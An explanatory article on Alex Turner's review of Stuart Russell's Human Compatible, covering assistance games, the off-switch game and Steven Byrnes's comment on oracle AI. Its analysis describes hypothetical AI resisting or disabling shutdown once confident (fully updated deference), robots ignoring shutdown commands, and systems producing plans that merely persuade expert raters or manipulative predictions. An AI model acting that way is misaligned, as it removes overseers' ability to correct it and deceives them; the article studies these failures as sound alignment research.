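# "Thoughts on Human-Compatible" (2019): Alex Turner's review of Stuart Russell's book and Steven Byrnes's part in the discussion

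## The review, its author and Russell's proposal

*Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* (2019) is Alex Turner's review of *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, in which the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a way to keep machines under human control even if they become more intelligent than people. Turner works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want. When he wrote the review, he had spent the previous two summers working at Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). He posted it on LessWrong, a community blog with a long-standing interest in alignment, and also keeps a copy on his own website. GreaterWrong (2019), an alternative front end to LessWrong, lists the post under Turner's username, TurnTrout, with a date of October 10, 2019 and 34 comments.

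Steven Byrnes wrote in the comments about AI that finds a plan without carrying it out. Byrnes trained as a physicist and works in Boston on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can learn to do well at more or less any task people can do. He focuses on "brain-like AGI", his term for a future AGI that learns and plans by algorithms like those of the human brain.

### The case against fixed objectives

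In *Human Compatible*, Russell criticizes the definition of success that AI researchers have used since the 1950s, under which a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. Machines have no objectives of their own, so people supply one and the machine optimizes it. Russell calls this the standard model and also finds it outside AI, where control engineers minimize a cost function, statisticians minimize a loss, and economists design policies to maximize welfare or profit. He doesn't dispute that the model works, but he worries that a capable enough machine will achieve whatever objective it has, including a wrong one.

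The objectives people give machines are nearly always wrong because they are incomplete. Russell uses a request for coffee as an example in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019). Someone who asks for coffee means that, on the whole, they would rather have coffee than not. They don't mean that the other person should empty their bank account or walk 300 miles across a desert to get it. A human listener understands this without being told. A machine built on the standard model has only the stated objective, so the preferences the speaker left out don't affect its choice of plan.

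A badly chosen objective is only a nuisance in a weak machine, because the designers can notice the bad behavior, reset the machine and try a better objective. Russell thinks these repairs have hidden the flaw in fixed objectives, since they work only if the machine can't prevent them. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent them if it can, even without a survival instinct, because it can't achieve the objective once somebody switches it off. It also has a reason to acquire money, computing power or anything else that makes success more certain. Russell compares the result to a chess match between humanity and a machine with conflicting aims, and he expects humanity to lose. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave much the same warning in 1960, after watching a checkers program learn to play better than the man who wrote it.

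Russell also argues that a small version of the failure has already happened. Social media companies built algorithms to maximize clicks. An algorithm can get more clicks by showing people what they like, but also by changing the people, since a user with more extreme views is easier to predict. In the book, Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In his later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says more carefully that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization. The later claim is much easier to defend, and the case against the standard model doesn't depend on the example. It needs only two premises, that people cannot write down everything they care about and that machines will get better at pursuing what people do write down.

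Russell's replacement is to call a machine beneficial to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve *our* objectives. That sounds like a small edit, but the objectives now sit in people's heads, where the machine can't read them off. He turns the idea into three principles for designers:

1. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
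3. Human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell uses "preferences" and "behavior" broadly. A person's preferences are how they would rank whole future lives if they could watch each one in full detail before choosing. He doesn't assume that people act rationally on those rankings, only that the rankings are roughly consistent. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) counts requests, commands, inaction and even the artifacts and social structures that people have built as behavior. Russell's proposed machine therefore treats a spoken order as strong evidence about what the speaker wants, and weighs it against everything else it has learned about people.

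Russell's proposal relies most on the second principle, that the machine is uncertain about the objective. The obvious objection is that this uncertainty may not affect what the machine does. AI researchers have long known that it can drop out of the mathematics. If a machine thinks that one of two reward functions is correct, with equal probability, and maximizes expected reward, it will behave exactly like a machine that is certain of the average of the two. Russell replies that this equivalence holds only if no further evidence about the objective can ever arrive. Once the machine can learn more by watching or asking, the two machines will behave differently. "Reward uncertainty", the usual name for this approach, refers to the uncertainty together with some way of reducing it by observing people.

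### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The formal version of this idea predates the book. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) defined a game of the same name, or CIRL, for one human and one robot. Russell now prefers the broader name "assistance game". Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone is trying to achieve by watching what they do. In the cooperative version, the person knows the robot is watching and can act accordingly.

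A CIRL game has a set of world states S and a set of actions for each player, A^H for the human and A^R for the robot. A rule T gives the probability of the next state, given the current state and both players' actions. The human's preferences, θ, are one member of a set Θ of possible preferences. A reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) measures how good it is for a person with preferences θ when the human takes action a^H and the robot takes action a^R in state s. A distribution P₀ gives the probabilities of starting states and values of θ, and a discount factor γ sets the weight given to later rewards.

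Play begins with a draw of θ from P₀. The human sees θ and the robot does not, although both know the distribution. At every step, both see the current state, act, and see what the other did. They share a single payoff, the human's reward, so the robot has no separate interests to trade off against the human's. The robot cannot observe this reward during play, so it has to learn about it from the human's behavior. The setup conveniently draws θ from the robot's own starting distribution, so the true value is always among the possibilities that the robot considers.

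A robot can share a person's payoff without sharing their tastes. If it watches someone every morning, it should learn that the person wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with office supplies. To the human, each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, since one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that expects people to act this way would conclude that θ is below 0.5, estimate it at 0.25, the middle of that range, and make 90 staples. Those are worth 45.9 to this person, whereas 50 of each would have been worth 50.

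So the human does better by making one of each, which loses 0.02 now and gains 4.1 later. More generally, making two staples, followed by 90 more, is worth 92(1 − θ), while making one of each, followed by 50 of each, is worth 51. The second is worth more when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, the cutoff for paperclips is 51/92. Between these cutoffs, the human's best move is to make one of each, even though a person working alone would do that only when θ was exactly 0.5. The shared payoff gives the human a reason to teach without being told to, and gives the robot a reason to learn.

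The same paper has an experiment with a simulated robot on a grid, where different places carry different rewards. In one kind of demonstration, the demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there. In the other, it toured the good areas to show the robot where they were. Over 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot learned more from the tour on every measure. This is decent evidence that the theory describes good teaching, but little evidence about whether people teach this way, because a program played the human too.

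Solving these games is hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a CIRL game reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker with a hidden variable, and that the robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ. The reduction assumes that someone can program both players with a coordinated strategy, which they concede is "clearly infeasible in reality". *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be perfectly rational, but the games its method could solve were still far simpler than anything a household robot would face.

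### The off-switch game

Russell mainly wants reward uncertainty to produce a machine that lets people turn it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this in a game with very few moves. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is u. The human knows u, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. Being off is worth 0.

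Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −20. Suppose also that the human judges correctly, allowing the action when it is good and pressing the switch when it is bad.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
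| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so a robot that had to decide alone would do best to switch itself off. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human allows the action in the good case and blocks it in the bad one. The robot defers because it is maximizing value for the human, who knows which case is which when the robot doesn't. It needs no built-in respect for the switch.

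In general, with a human who judges correctly, the value of deferring over the robot's best alternative is

E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. The first term is what the robot expects if someone who knows u picks the better of acting and stopping. The second is what it expects if it has to pick for itself, knowing only the average. In the example the difference is 6 − 0 = 6. It can never be negative, because max(u, 0) is at least as large as u and at least as large as 0 whatever u turns out to be. It is strictly positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. This is the familiar result that free information never hurts a rational decision-maker, applied to an off switch. It also shows where the averaging trick goes wrong: a robot that replaced its beliefs with their average, −2, would see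 nothing to gain by asking.

But waiting helps the robot only if the human presses the switch for a reason. If the switch went off at random half the time, say because of lightning, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to shut itself down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot never gains by deferring if it treats the human as a random part of its surroundings.

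The same paper makes two qualifications. The first is that an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch, since the car is fairly sure what it ought to do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether it is doing it. The second is that designers who make a machine more uncertain for safety's sake will get one that defers more but, past a certain point, is less useful. Its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from. The most useful robot in the paper's model is exactly as uncertain as its evidence warrants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a variant in which the human first communicates preferences to the robot, and its results are compatible. With a fully rational human, the robot never disables its off switch. With a human of limited rationality, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

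The theorem is thus narrower than the book's claim. Russell writes that uncertain machines "will necessarily defer to humans" and will let people correct them and switch them off. The mathematics shows only that a robot gains by deferring if it is unsure whether its plan is good *and* the person is a good enough judge. Russell's "necessarily" leaves out these conditions, so a general reader won't see them. The result is still an improvement on the standard model, where a machine certain of its objective has no reason to wait for anyone who might make a mistake.

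### What Turner praised

Turner liked the book a great deal, and most of his praise is for the way Russell explains the problem. He thought it would help AI professionals understand the main arguments and avoid "classic missteps". In his view, Russell treats the common objections fairly and assumes that most people who raise them do so in good faith. Turner did wish Russell had been "a little less sassy" with Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who disagrees with Russell. Fair treatment of objections mattered to Turner because, soon after he began worrying about AGI, he had heard a professional dismiss the whole subject with an insult.

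He put even more weight on how the book teaches its readers. Russell tells them that with practice they can learn to spot how achieving almost any fixed objective could end in disaster, and then shows them how. Turner compared this to teaching people to fish. He also praised the passages on wireheading and instrumental subgoals, writing, "These bits are so, so good." In wireheading, a system tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing the job the signal was meant to measure. Instrumental subgoals are intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, that help with nearly any final aim.

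Turner concluded that the book is "a key tool for outreach", since it put one of the most distinguished AI researchers on the side of taking the risk seriously. Judea Pearl, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, wrote on the cover that the book had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns". This was a little evidence for Turner's conclusion, because Pearl is the sort of specialist whom Russell said he hoped to persuade, but one endorsement doesn't show how the field at large would respond.

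Turner was more guarded about the research agenda. He read it as reward uncertainty in some extension of CIRL, with corrections for human irrationality and a way of adding up the preferences of everybody on Earth, perhaps giving less weight to motives like envy. He then considered just one irrational human and one robot. Before raising any doubts, he warned that he was responding to an agenda "as communicated in a nontechnical book for the general public", and he suspected that Russell had more to say than the book included. The warning is fair, but it applies less to the one-human, one-robot case, which had already been published with definitions and proofs. Turner's objections to relying on uncertainty about preferences are mostly about that case.

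## Turner's objections to relying on uncertainty about preferences

A robot in the off-switch game defers because the person knows something about the action that the robot doesn't. In *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, Turner's first worry is that a good learner will use this reason up. He quotes the argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who calls it the problem of fully updated deference. It has four steps:

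1. The robot accepts correction only because correction carries information about what people want.
2. The robot can also get this information by watching people.
3. A capable robot will eventually learn everything about their preferences that it can expect to learn.
4. From then on, correction tells it nothing new, so it does whatever looks best on its final beliefs, even if people try to stop it.

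### When deferring stops paying

In the earlier off-switch example, the robot gave the action a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20, and deferring was worth 6. Suppose the robot keeps watching until it is sure the action is worth +10. If the person always judges correctly, acting and deferring are both worth 10, so deferring gains nothing. If the person is wrong one time in ten, deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot prefers to act.

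This is harmless if the action really is worth +10. But if the robot is sure of +10 and the action is really worth −20, the robot does the same calculation and acts, and the person loses 20. If the robot had waited, the same fallible person would have stopped it nine times in ten, for an average loss of 2.

| Case | Act at once | Defer |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's estimate, if the person never errs | 10 | 10 |
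| Robot's estimate, if the person errs one time in ten | 10 | 9 |
| Actual average result, if the action is worth −20 and the person errs one time in ten | −20 | −2 |

Acting without deferring can be the better choice even when the robot isn't certain that the action is good. Suppose a good action is worth 10 and a bad one −20, and the person misjudges either kind one time in ten. If p is the robot's probability that the action is good, deferring is worth 9p − 2(1 − p) and acting is worth 10p − 20(1 − p). Acting is worth more when p is above 18/19, or about 95 percent.

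A robot that can foresee this has a reason to resist earlier, while it is still unsure. The off-switch game leaves out this option because it ends after one decision. In the earlier example of the 60/40 robot and a person who never errs, suppose the robot could block the switch, watch people until it knew whether the action was good, and fall back on another task worth 5 if it wasn't. Blocking the switch would be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, compared with 6 for deferring. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues flagged this problem themselves, noting that a robot with another source of the same information may prefer to disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

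### Whether the robot's final beliefs can be wrong

If the robot's estimates are right, the person also gets 8 rather than 6. So the objection matters only if the robot can become confident in something false.

Russell's answer is that designers should ensure realizability, which means that the true preferences are among the possibilities the machine considers. A learner that starts by giving the truth zero probability will never raise that probability, whatever the evidence. For example, a robot that describes coffee only by price and temperature can't learn that somebody wants decaf. Russell therefore also wants machines to add features they hadn't considered. They would start with simple hypotheses and expand the set when these explain people's behavior badly.

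Turner thought this only partly dealt with the problem. Even with the true preferences on the list, he didn't see what would stop an AI from working out how the human behaves, updating, and then refusing correction. He allowed that this might be fine if one could be really confident of extracting the true preferences. Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at CHAI, argued more firmly that fully updated deference is a problem only if the AI's belief is wrong. An AI that has learned all it can and reached the right belief, he said, already knows that people don't want to be killed, and should act in their interests without an off switch.

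Shah is right about that, but people want an off switch mainly for cases where the AI is wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows its value. One robot in ten has a sign error and values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human says, because it values that action more for either value of θ. When θ is 1, the robot values the action at 54, but the human loses 50. This happens in 5 percent of games and lowers the human's average score by 2.5. The human can't gain more than 2 in any game, so they lose on average however well they play.

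Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot treats the command as evidence about θ, and neither value of θ gives it a reason to stop. Carey then hard-coded the robot to obey the command. This let the human ask for the safe action and then command a shutdown, for an average of 0.9. But the losses returned once the robot could take a route where nobody could give the command. Rewarding the robot for shutting down made the working robots shut down too. Giving it exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing worked only if avoiding the button lowered its reward.

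We can't estimate how likely such errors are from a toy game, but the game does show that the off-switch theorem relies on the assumption that the robot's beliefs about θ follow from a correct prior and a correct reward function. Carey argues that a last-resort safeguard shouldn't depend on those. He would prefer shutdown to depend on something like one small module that engineers can verify.

One reader also objected to Shah's reply, suggesting that an AI might predict people's behavior as well as we do while using concepts that don't match ours, with nothing corresponding to "human" or "killed". Shah said he would count that as a wrong belief, but the reader was reluctant to call it wrong because the model would make the same predictions as a right one. Russell's remedy has the machine look for new hypotheses when it predicts poorly, so a model that predicts well with the wrong concepts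 would never trigger that search.

Scott Alexander (2022), in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, got Russell and Yudkowsky to argue the point directly. Alexander imagines an AI with only three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It makes blue paperclips, and its programmer tries to switch it off. The AI learns that blue paperclips were wrong, but by its own standards it does better to resist, find out which of the other two people want, and fill the universe with those.

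Russell objected that this AI could exist only if somebody gave it a prior that ruled out everything people really want. He said a machine with a sensible prior would keep asking permission and acting cautiously. He added that if maximizing a slightly wrong utility function still gives people 99.9 percent of what the right one would, they are probably far better off than they would be on their own. Yudkowsky answered that every rule anyone knows how to write down would leave the AI with values far from human ones, and that the AI stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. Alexander concluded that their central disagreement is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that can't be corrected.

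Neither man has evidence that settles this. But Yudkowsky also made a point that doesn't depend on his pessimism. Even if the learning rule is good enough that people never need to stop the AI, they still can't stop it, and if its programmers left out a line of code, the AI won't let them add it. So in the long run Russell's proposal works only if the robot learns people's preferences correctly. The robot is willing to be switched off while it is still learning from people, but that willingness can't serve as a backup if the learning fails.

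### Preferences, beliefs and mistakes

Turner's second objection, made in just one sentence, is that the robot needs a good enough model of human mistakes and has to figure out people's beliefs while it is learning what they prefer. Otherwise, the learning can fail. For example, someone might leave home without an umbrella and get soaked. They may like rain, have believed a bad forecast, or have forgotten the umbrella. To help tomorrow, a robot should do something different in each case, but all three explanations fit what it saw. Behavior comes from preferences, beliefs and mistakes together, so the robot can infer preferences only by assuming something about the other two. If it assumes that people always choose well, it will conclude that this person enjoys getting wet.

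Alexander wondered what an AI would make of him writing and deleting the same article several times while cursing the keyboard. He argued that designers who wanted to avoid hard-coding his preferences would instead have to hard-code rules for interpreting him, and would have to get those rules right the first time. Russell replied that this is still progress, because someone who can't work out the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head can still write down a square-root algorithm and prove it correct. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he didn't think anybody had such a rule.

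*The Specification Trap* (2025) extends the objection with an idea from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. If some human values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can rank them against each other, then the "true utility function" that the machine in an assistance game tries to estimate doesn't exist. Realizability would then fail however long the machine's list of possibilities was, because there would be no true function to include. This seems too strong in practice, since a robot could still learn the many preferences that people do rank. But the argument does bear on Russell's assumption that people's rankings of whole future lives are roughly consistent.

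A wrong model of the person can also make the robot uncorrectable even when the person's true preferences are among those it considers possible. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a block-building game. Two blocks stand in a column, and the person and the robot each add one more. The person wants either shape A, with both new blocks at the side, or shape B, with one at the side and one on top, added in either order. The robot uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, so it interprets the person's move as if the person were working alone.

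Suppose the robot starts 80 percent confident that the person wants B, but the person wants A and puts their block at the side. Someone who wanted A would always do that, and someone who wanted B would do it half the time, so the robot's probability for A rises from 0.2 to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person starts with the top, the robot becomes sure of B and fills in the side. Nothing the person does will get them A, and the same is true whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below one third.

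Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this with a robot that expects people to choose their moves with its response in mind. Someone who wanted B would now put a block on top, since that gets the robot's cooperation most reliably. Someone who puts a block at the side must therefore want A. They prove that this works when every goal has its own signal, the person loses nothing by sending it, and the person is extremely rational. Their example is tiny, but it usefully corrects the exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky, which is mostly about the prior. In their example, the prior includes the truth, and the robot's theory of how people act causes the problem.

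### Finding the person in the model

Turner's third objection is that it is hard to specify the person the AI should learn from. An advanced AI will build its own internal model of the world, which Turner expects to become accurate because accuracy is useful to the AI. To serve one person's preferences, the AI has to identify that person in the model. But its designers must specify who they mean before they switch it on, when the model doesn't exist yet, and the model may end up dividing the world into unfamiliar categories. They could fix part of the model's structure in advance so that they have something to point to, but the AI might then have a reason to change that part to predict better.

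If the designers pointed the AI at something close to the person but not quite the person, the outcome could be bad because the AI would extrapolate that thing's preferences instead. Turner thought the result would depend heavily on exactly what the designers had pointed to. He doubted that the problem had a clean solution, though he called this a strong belief weakly held.

A similar difficulty comes up in Alexander's account, where Russell objected that only AI based on deep learning is hard to point at a chosen goal, since old-fashioned search programs pursue goals that programmers specify. Yudkowsky answered that programmers can train a system to make a webcam image look a certain way, but they don't know how to direct it at the actual paperclips that cause the image. Russell's point helps if future systems have parts that programmers can read and write, but much less if the world model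 is the learned part, as in the situation Turner describes.

### Too much to get right

Turner knew that listing unsolved problems is a weak reply to a research agenda, since the point of research is to solve them. His main objection was that the approach based on uncertainty seemed to him "quite demanding on getting component after component 'right enough.'" The machine needs a prior that includes the true preferences, a model of human error, an account of what people believe, and a reliable way to locate the human. Turner worried less about the difficulty of these than about how badly things might go if one of them was somewhat off. He wanted designs that degrade gracefully, and gave approval-directed agents as an example.

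A defender could reply that reward uncertainty provides its own safety margin, because people can correct the other components while the machine still defers. Shah found this plausible but wasn't sure it would be enough. Carey's game and the block game both count against it, because in each the faulty component stops the correction from working. Turner's complaint therefore seems to me stronger than any of the three objections alone, though nobody has measured how large an error a realistic system could tolerate.

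### Turner's later note about reward

Turner has since added a disclaimer to the copy of the review on his website. The review treats reward functions as in some sense specifying goals, which he now calls a misconception. He now thinks that reward during training strengthens the computations that led to it, so a system rewarded for putting trash away may come to care about trash without ever caring about reward.

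The note weakens one step of the third objection. Turner had said that an AI's world model would become accurate because accuracy helps it maximize the reward signal. If trained systems don't aim at reward, accuracy needs another explanation, such as its usefulness for whatever they do aim at. The problem of pointing to a person still applies, and so does the second objection, because it concerns inference from behavior and doesn't depend on any claim about training.

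Fully updated deference is a claim about agents that maximize expected value on explicit beliefs, and it still holds for them. The note makes it less clear that training would produce such an agent. But this is equally a problem for Russell, because designers can't give a trained system an uncertain goal just by writing the uncertainty into its reward function. Alexander makes the related point that modern training has no natural place for moral uncertainty.

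Turner's later view is disputed. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online question responding to it, cites the writer Gwern's argument that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms optimize for reward. Turner has also become less confident that trained systems won't seek reward, because language models have the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins.

### Assistance games in practice

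When Turner wrote, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small settings, with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), including Russell, studied an assistance game in a version of Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person and an AI assistant build a house together on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, but only the person can see the plan. They share a reward of +1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

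A standard reinforcement learning algorithm did badly here because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next move, suggests actions, and estimates how well things are going. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero then uses the predictions to compare possible sequences of moves.

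Laidlaw and colleagues tested the result with a simulated human, against one assistant trained to predict human building and another further trained to imitate an expert human assistant:

| Assistant | Actions by the simulated human | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict human building | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate an expert | 241 | 2.9% |
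| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it built the walls too high and the player broke a block or two, it removed the remaining extra blocks itself.

This is good evidence that assistance games can scale, and it partly tests the second objection. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human players. The two that assumed people pursue their goals near-optimally predicted real players very poorly and built much too fast. They chose a model that combined imitation of real players with planning, and needed only 18 recorded games from five people to train it. But the players could see the plan as a transparent blueprint, so the assistant never had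 to distinguish what they wanted from a false belief about it.

The experiment doesn't test the other two objections. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, and the rule for scoring them was correct, so the assistant never faced a kind of goal that its training had left out. The players could move, place blocks and break blocks, but they couldn't switch the assistant off. The game also identified the human for the assistant. A test of fully updated deference would need a shutdown option and an assistant that had become confident in the wrong sort of goal.

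Language models have made the method more practical. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that uses a language model to propose several readings of an ambiguous request. The assistant simulates how the user would answer a question and asks it only if the expected improvement is worth the user's trouble, which applies the reasoning of the off-switch game to questions. On household planning tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, while asking about one-fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned.

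The language model can propose new readings during the conversation, which gives a rough version of the expanding set of hypotheses that Russell wanted. But the method still can't find a reading that the model never proposes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also used a language model to simulate the users, although they made the simulated users differ from the assistant's internal model of them.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, again including Russell, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games played over many rounds. In the long run, a human and an assistant using these algorithms together earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity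 theory is false.

The guarantee depends on two assumptions that matter for Turner's objections. The first is that the assistant sees the reward after every round, whereas in CIRL the reward stays hidden from the robot. The second is that the person's preferences may change, but not in response to the assistant's actions, which rules out the kind of influence Russell fears from social media algorithms.

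*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) doesn't infer goals at all. It trains an assistant to write the predictable parts of a text or program, so that the person can spend their time on the important decisions. Because the assistant doesn't try to work out what the person wants, it doesn't need a theory of their beliefs and mistakes, but it also lacks Russell's reason for deferring to them.

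## Byrnes's comment: finding a plan without carrying it out

Byrnes joined a thread in the comments on *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*. A reader had started it by generalizing from Turner's example of approval-directed agents to the idea that an AI doesn't have to carry out whichever action scores best on its goal. The reader called this "decoupling action from utility" and compared an ordinary goal-seeking AI with three decoupled designs. The reader's example goal was maximizing paperclips, but the designs are easier to compare when the goal is something people want, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

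| Design | What the AI works out | What it then does |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist AI | Which action would do most to cure Alzheimer's | Carries out the action |
| Plan-printing AI | Which action would do most to cure Alzheimer's | Prints a description of the action |
| Approval-directed agent | Which action people would approve of if they heard it described | Carries out the action |
| Counterfactual oracle | Which prediction about a cure would come true if an unlikely event erased the prediction | Prints the prediction |

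The consequentialist AI is the kind of machine Russell warns about. It would take over every hospital in the country if that were the surest way to a cure. The plan-printing AI would find the same plan, but people could read it and reject it. The approval-directed agent does act, but it chooses actions by predicted approval rather than by their effect on the disease.

The counterfactual oracle is designed to avoid self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose researchers ask which drug will be the standard treatment in ten years. If the AI names one, the drug may attract so much funding that it becomes the standard even though a better candidate existed. The AI instead predicts what would happen if a random event erased its answer before anybody read it. If its designers score it only when the erasure really happens, it gains nothing by influencing readers. One commenter couldn't make sense of this,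 since most predictions are true or false whether or not somebody erases them. That holds for predictions of eclipses, but erasing a prediction that people would have acted on can change whether it comes true.

Another commenter compared the plan-printing AI to "tool AI", an idea that Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, described in 2012. Karnofsky's tool calculates which action would maximize something and then summarizes the calculation for its user. He saw no reason to expect a deceptive summary, because neither step includes an instruction to maximize anything in the world. His argument depends on programmers being able to separate the two steps.

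### The reply

The reply attributed to Byrnes opens with "I'm all for it!" The commenter knew of no fundamental problem with decoupling and thought people just had to figure out how to do it. The comment does not assess assistance games or mention brain-like AGI.

The attribution to Byrnes is inferred, but the evidence is strong. The comment links to "my post" in favor of such research and to an earlier proposal about self-supervised learning. *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (Byrnes, 2019) and *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (Byrnes, 2019), both posted on August 7, 2019, fit this description. The automatic list of incoming links under each post includes the same comment on Turner's review, posted at 1:07 UTC on October 12, 2019.

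Byrnes's main worry was end-to-end training, in which developers train a whole system on its final output instead of building and checking the parts separately. Suppose they ask for plans to cure Alzheimer's and reward the ones their experts find promising. They want a system that searches for a working plan and prints it, but they would also reward a system that searches for whatever makes the experts *think* they are looking at such a plan, which Byrnes called "super-dangerous".

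As long as the experts can tell good plans from bad ones, the two systems earn the same rewards. Suppose one plan has a 40 percent chance of working and the experts would estimate 50 percent. Another has a 5 percent chance, but its wording is so persuasive that they would estimate 90 percent. The system that looks for working plans prints the first, while the system that looks for convincing plans prints the second and gets the higher reward. Karnofsky's argument doesn't help here, because the developers never wrote a separate printing step.

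Byrnes thought this was probably what the commenter ofer had in mind when raising the inner alignment problem, which is that a trained system may pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on. The term fits only loosely, because if the experts' ratings are the reward, a system that produces convincing plans is pursuing what the training rewarded, so the reward is also flawed.

### Self-supervised learning as a way around the problem

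Byrnes suggested that self-supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict hidden parts of its data from the rest, might produce a decoupled system. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, learned this way from text. A system that understands biology better can more accurately fill in a result blanked out of a biology journal article, and Byrnes expected training to keep pushing the system toward better understanding, even beyond the level of any human expert.

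He saw two advantages over rewarding a system for good answers. Developers don't need a supply of correct answers to the questions they most want to ask, such as how to cure Alzheimer's. They also train only the system's model of the world, and decide afterwards how people will get answers out of it. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Byrnes proposed four constraints:

- The system answers questions and takes no other action.
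- People ask it only about worlds without AGI.
- Developers choose all the training data in advance, including its order, and freeze the model once training ends.
- People get answers through the system's existing ability to fill in blanks, not through a new interface.

Byrnes believed that, under these constraints, the system would not use its world model to plan toward real-world consequences. He answered the concern that a system trained to predict would try to make the world more predictable, perhaps by threatening people into feeding it files full of zeros. After each wrong prediction, he replied, training changes the model so that it would have been more likely to get that particular blank right. Since the next blank is already fixed, threatening people can't improve the model's score, and further training would be as likely to remove such a strategy as to create it.

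That reply depends on the data being fixed. Two weeks later, in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (Byrnes, 2019), Byrnes described how a system in an interactive environment might start giving manipulative answers instead of pure predictions if its world model comes to include the effects of its own outputs. He then added a note to the original post saying he was less confident in his argument. This is probably why he warned in his comment on Turner's review that the approach might be "less safe than it first appears".

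A reader of the original post also objected that a system trained on medical textbooks would predict what people write about curing Alzheimer's rather than find a cure. Byrnes thought developers might attach a special marker to the 50 clearest and most insightful journal articles ever written, then include the marker in their question. This could work if the system learned to associate the marker with insight in general, but it might equally learn to imitate the style of good articles. Byrnes agreed that getting the knowledge out of the system was a hard open problem.

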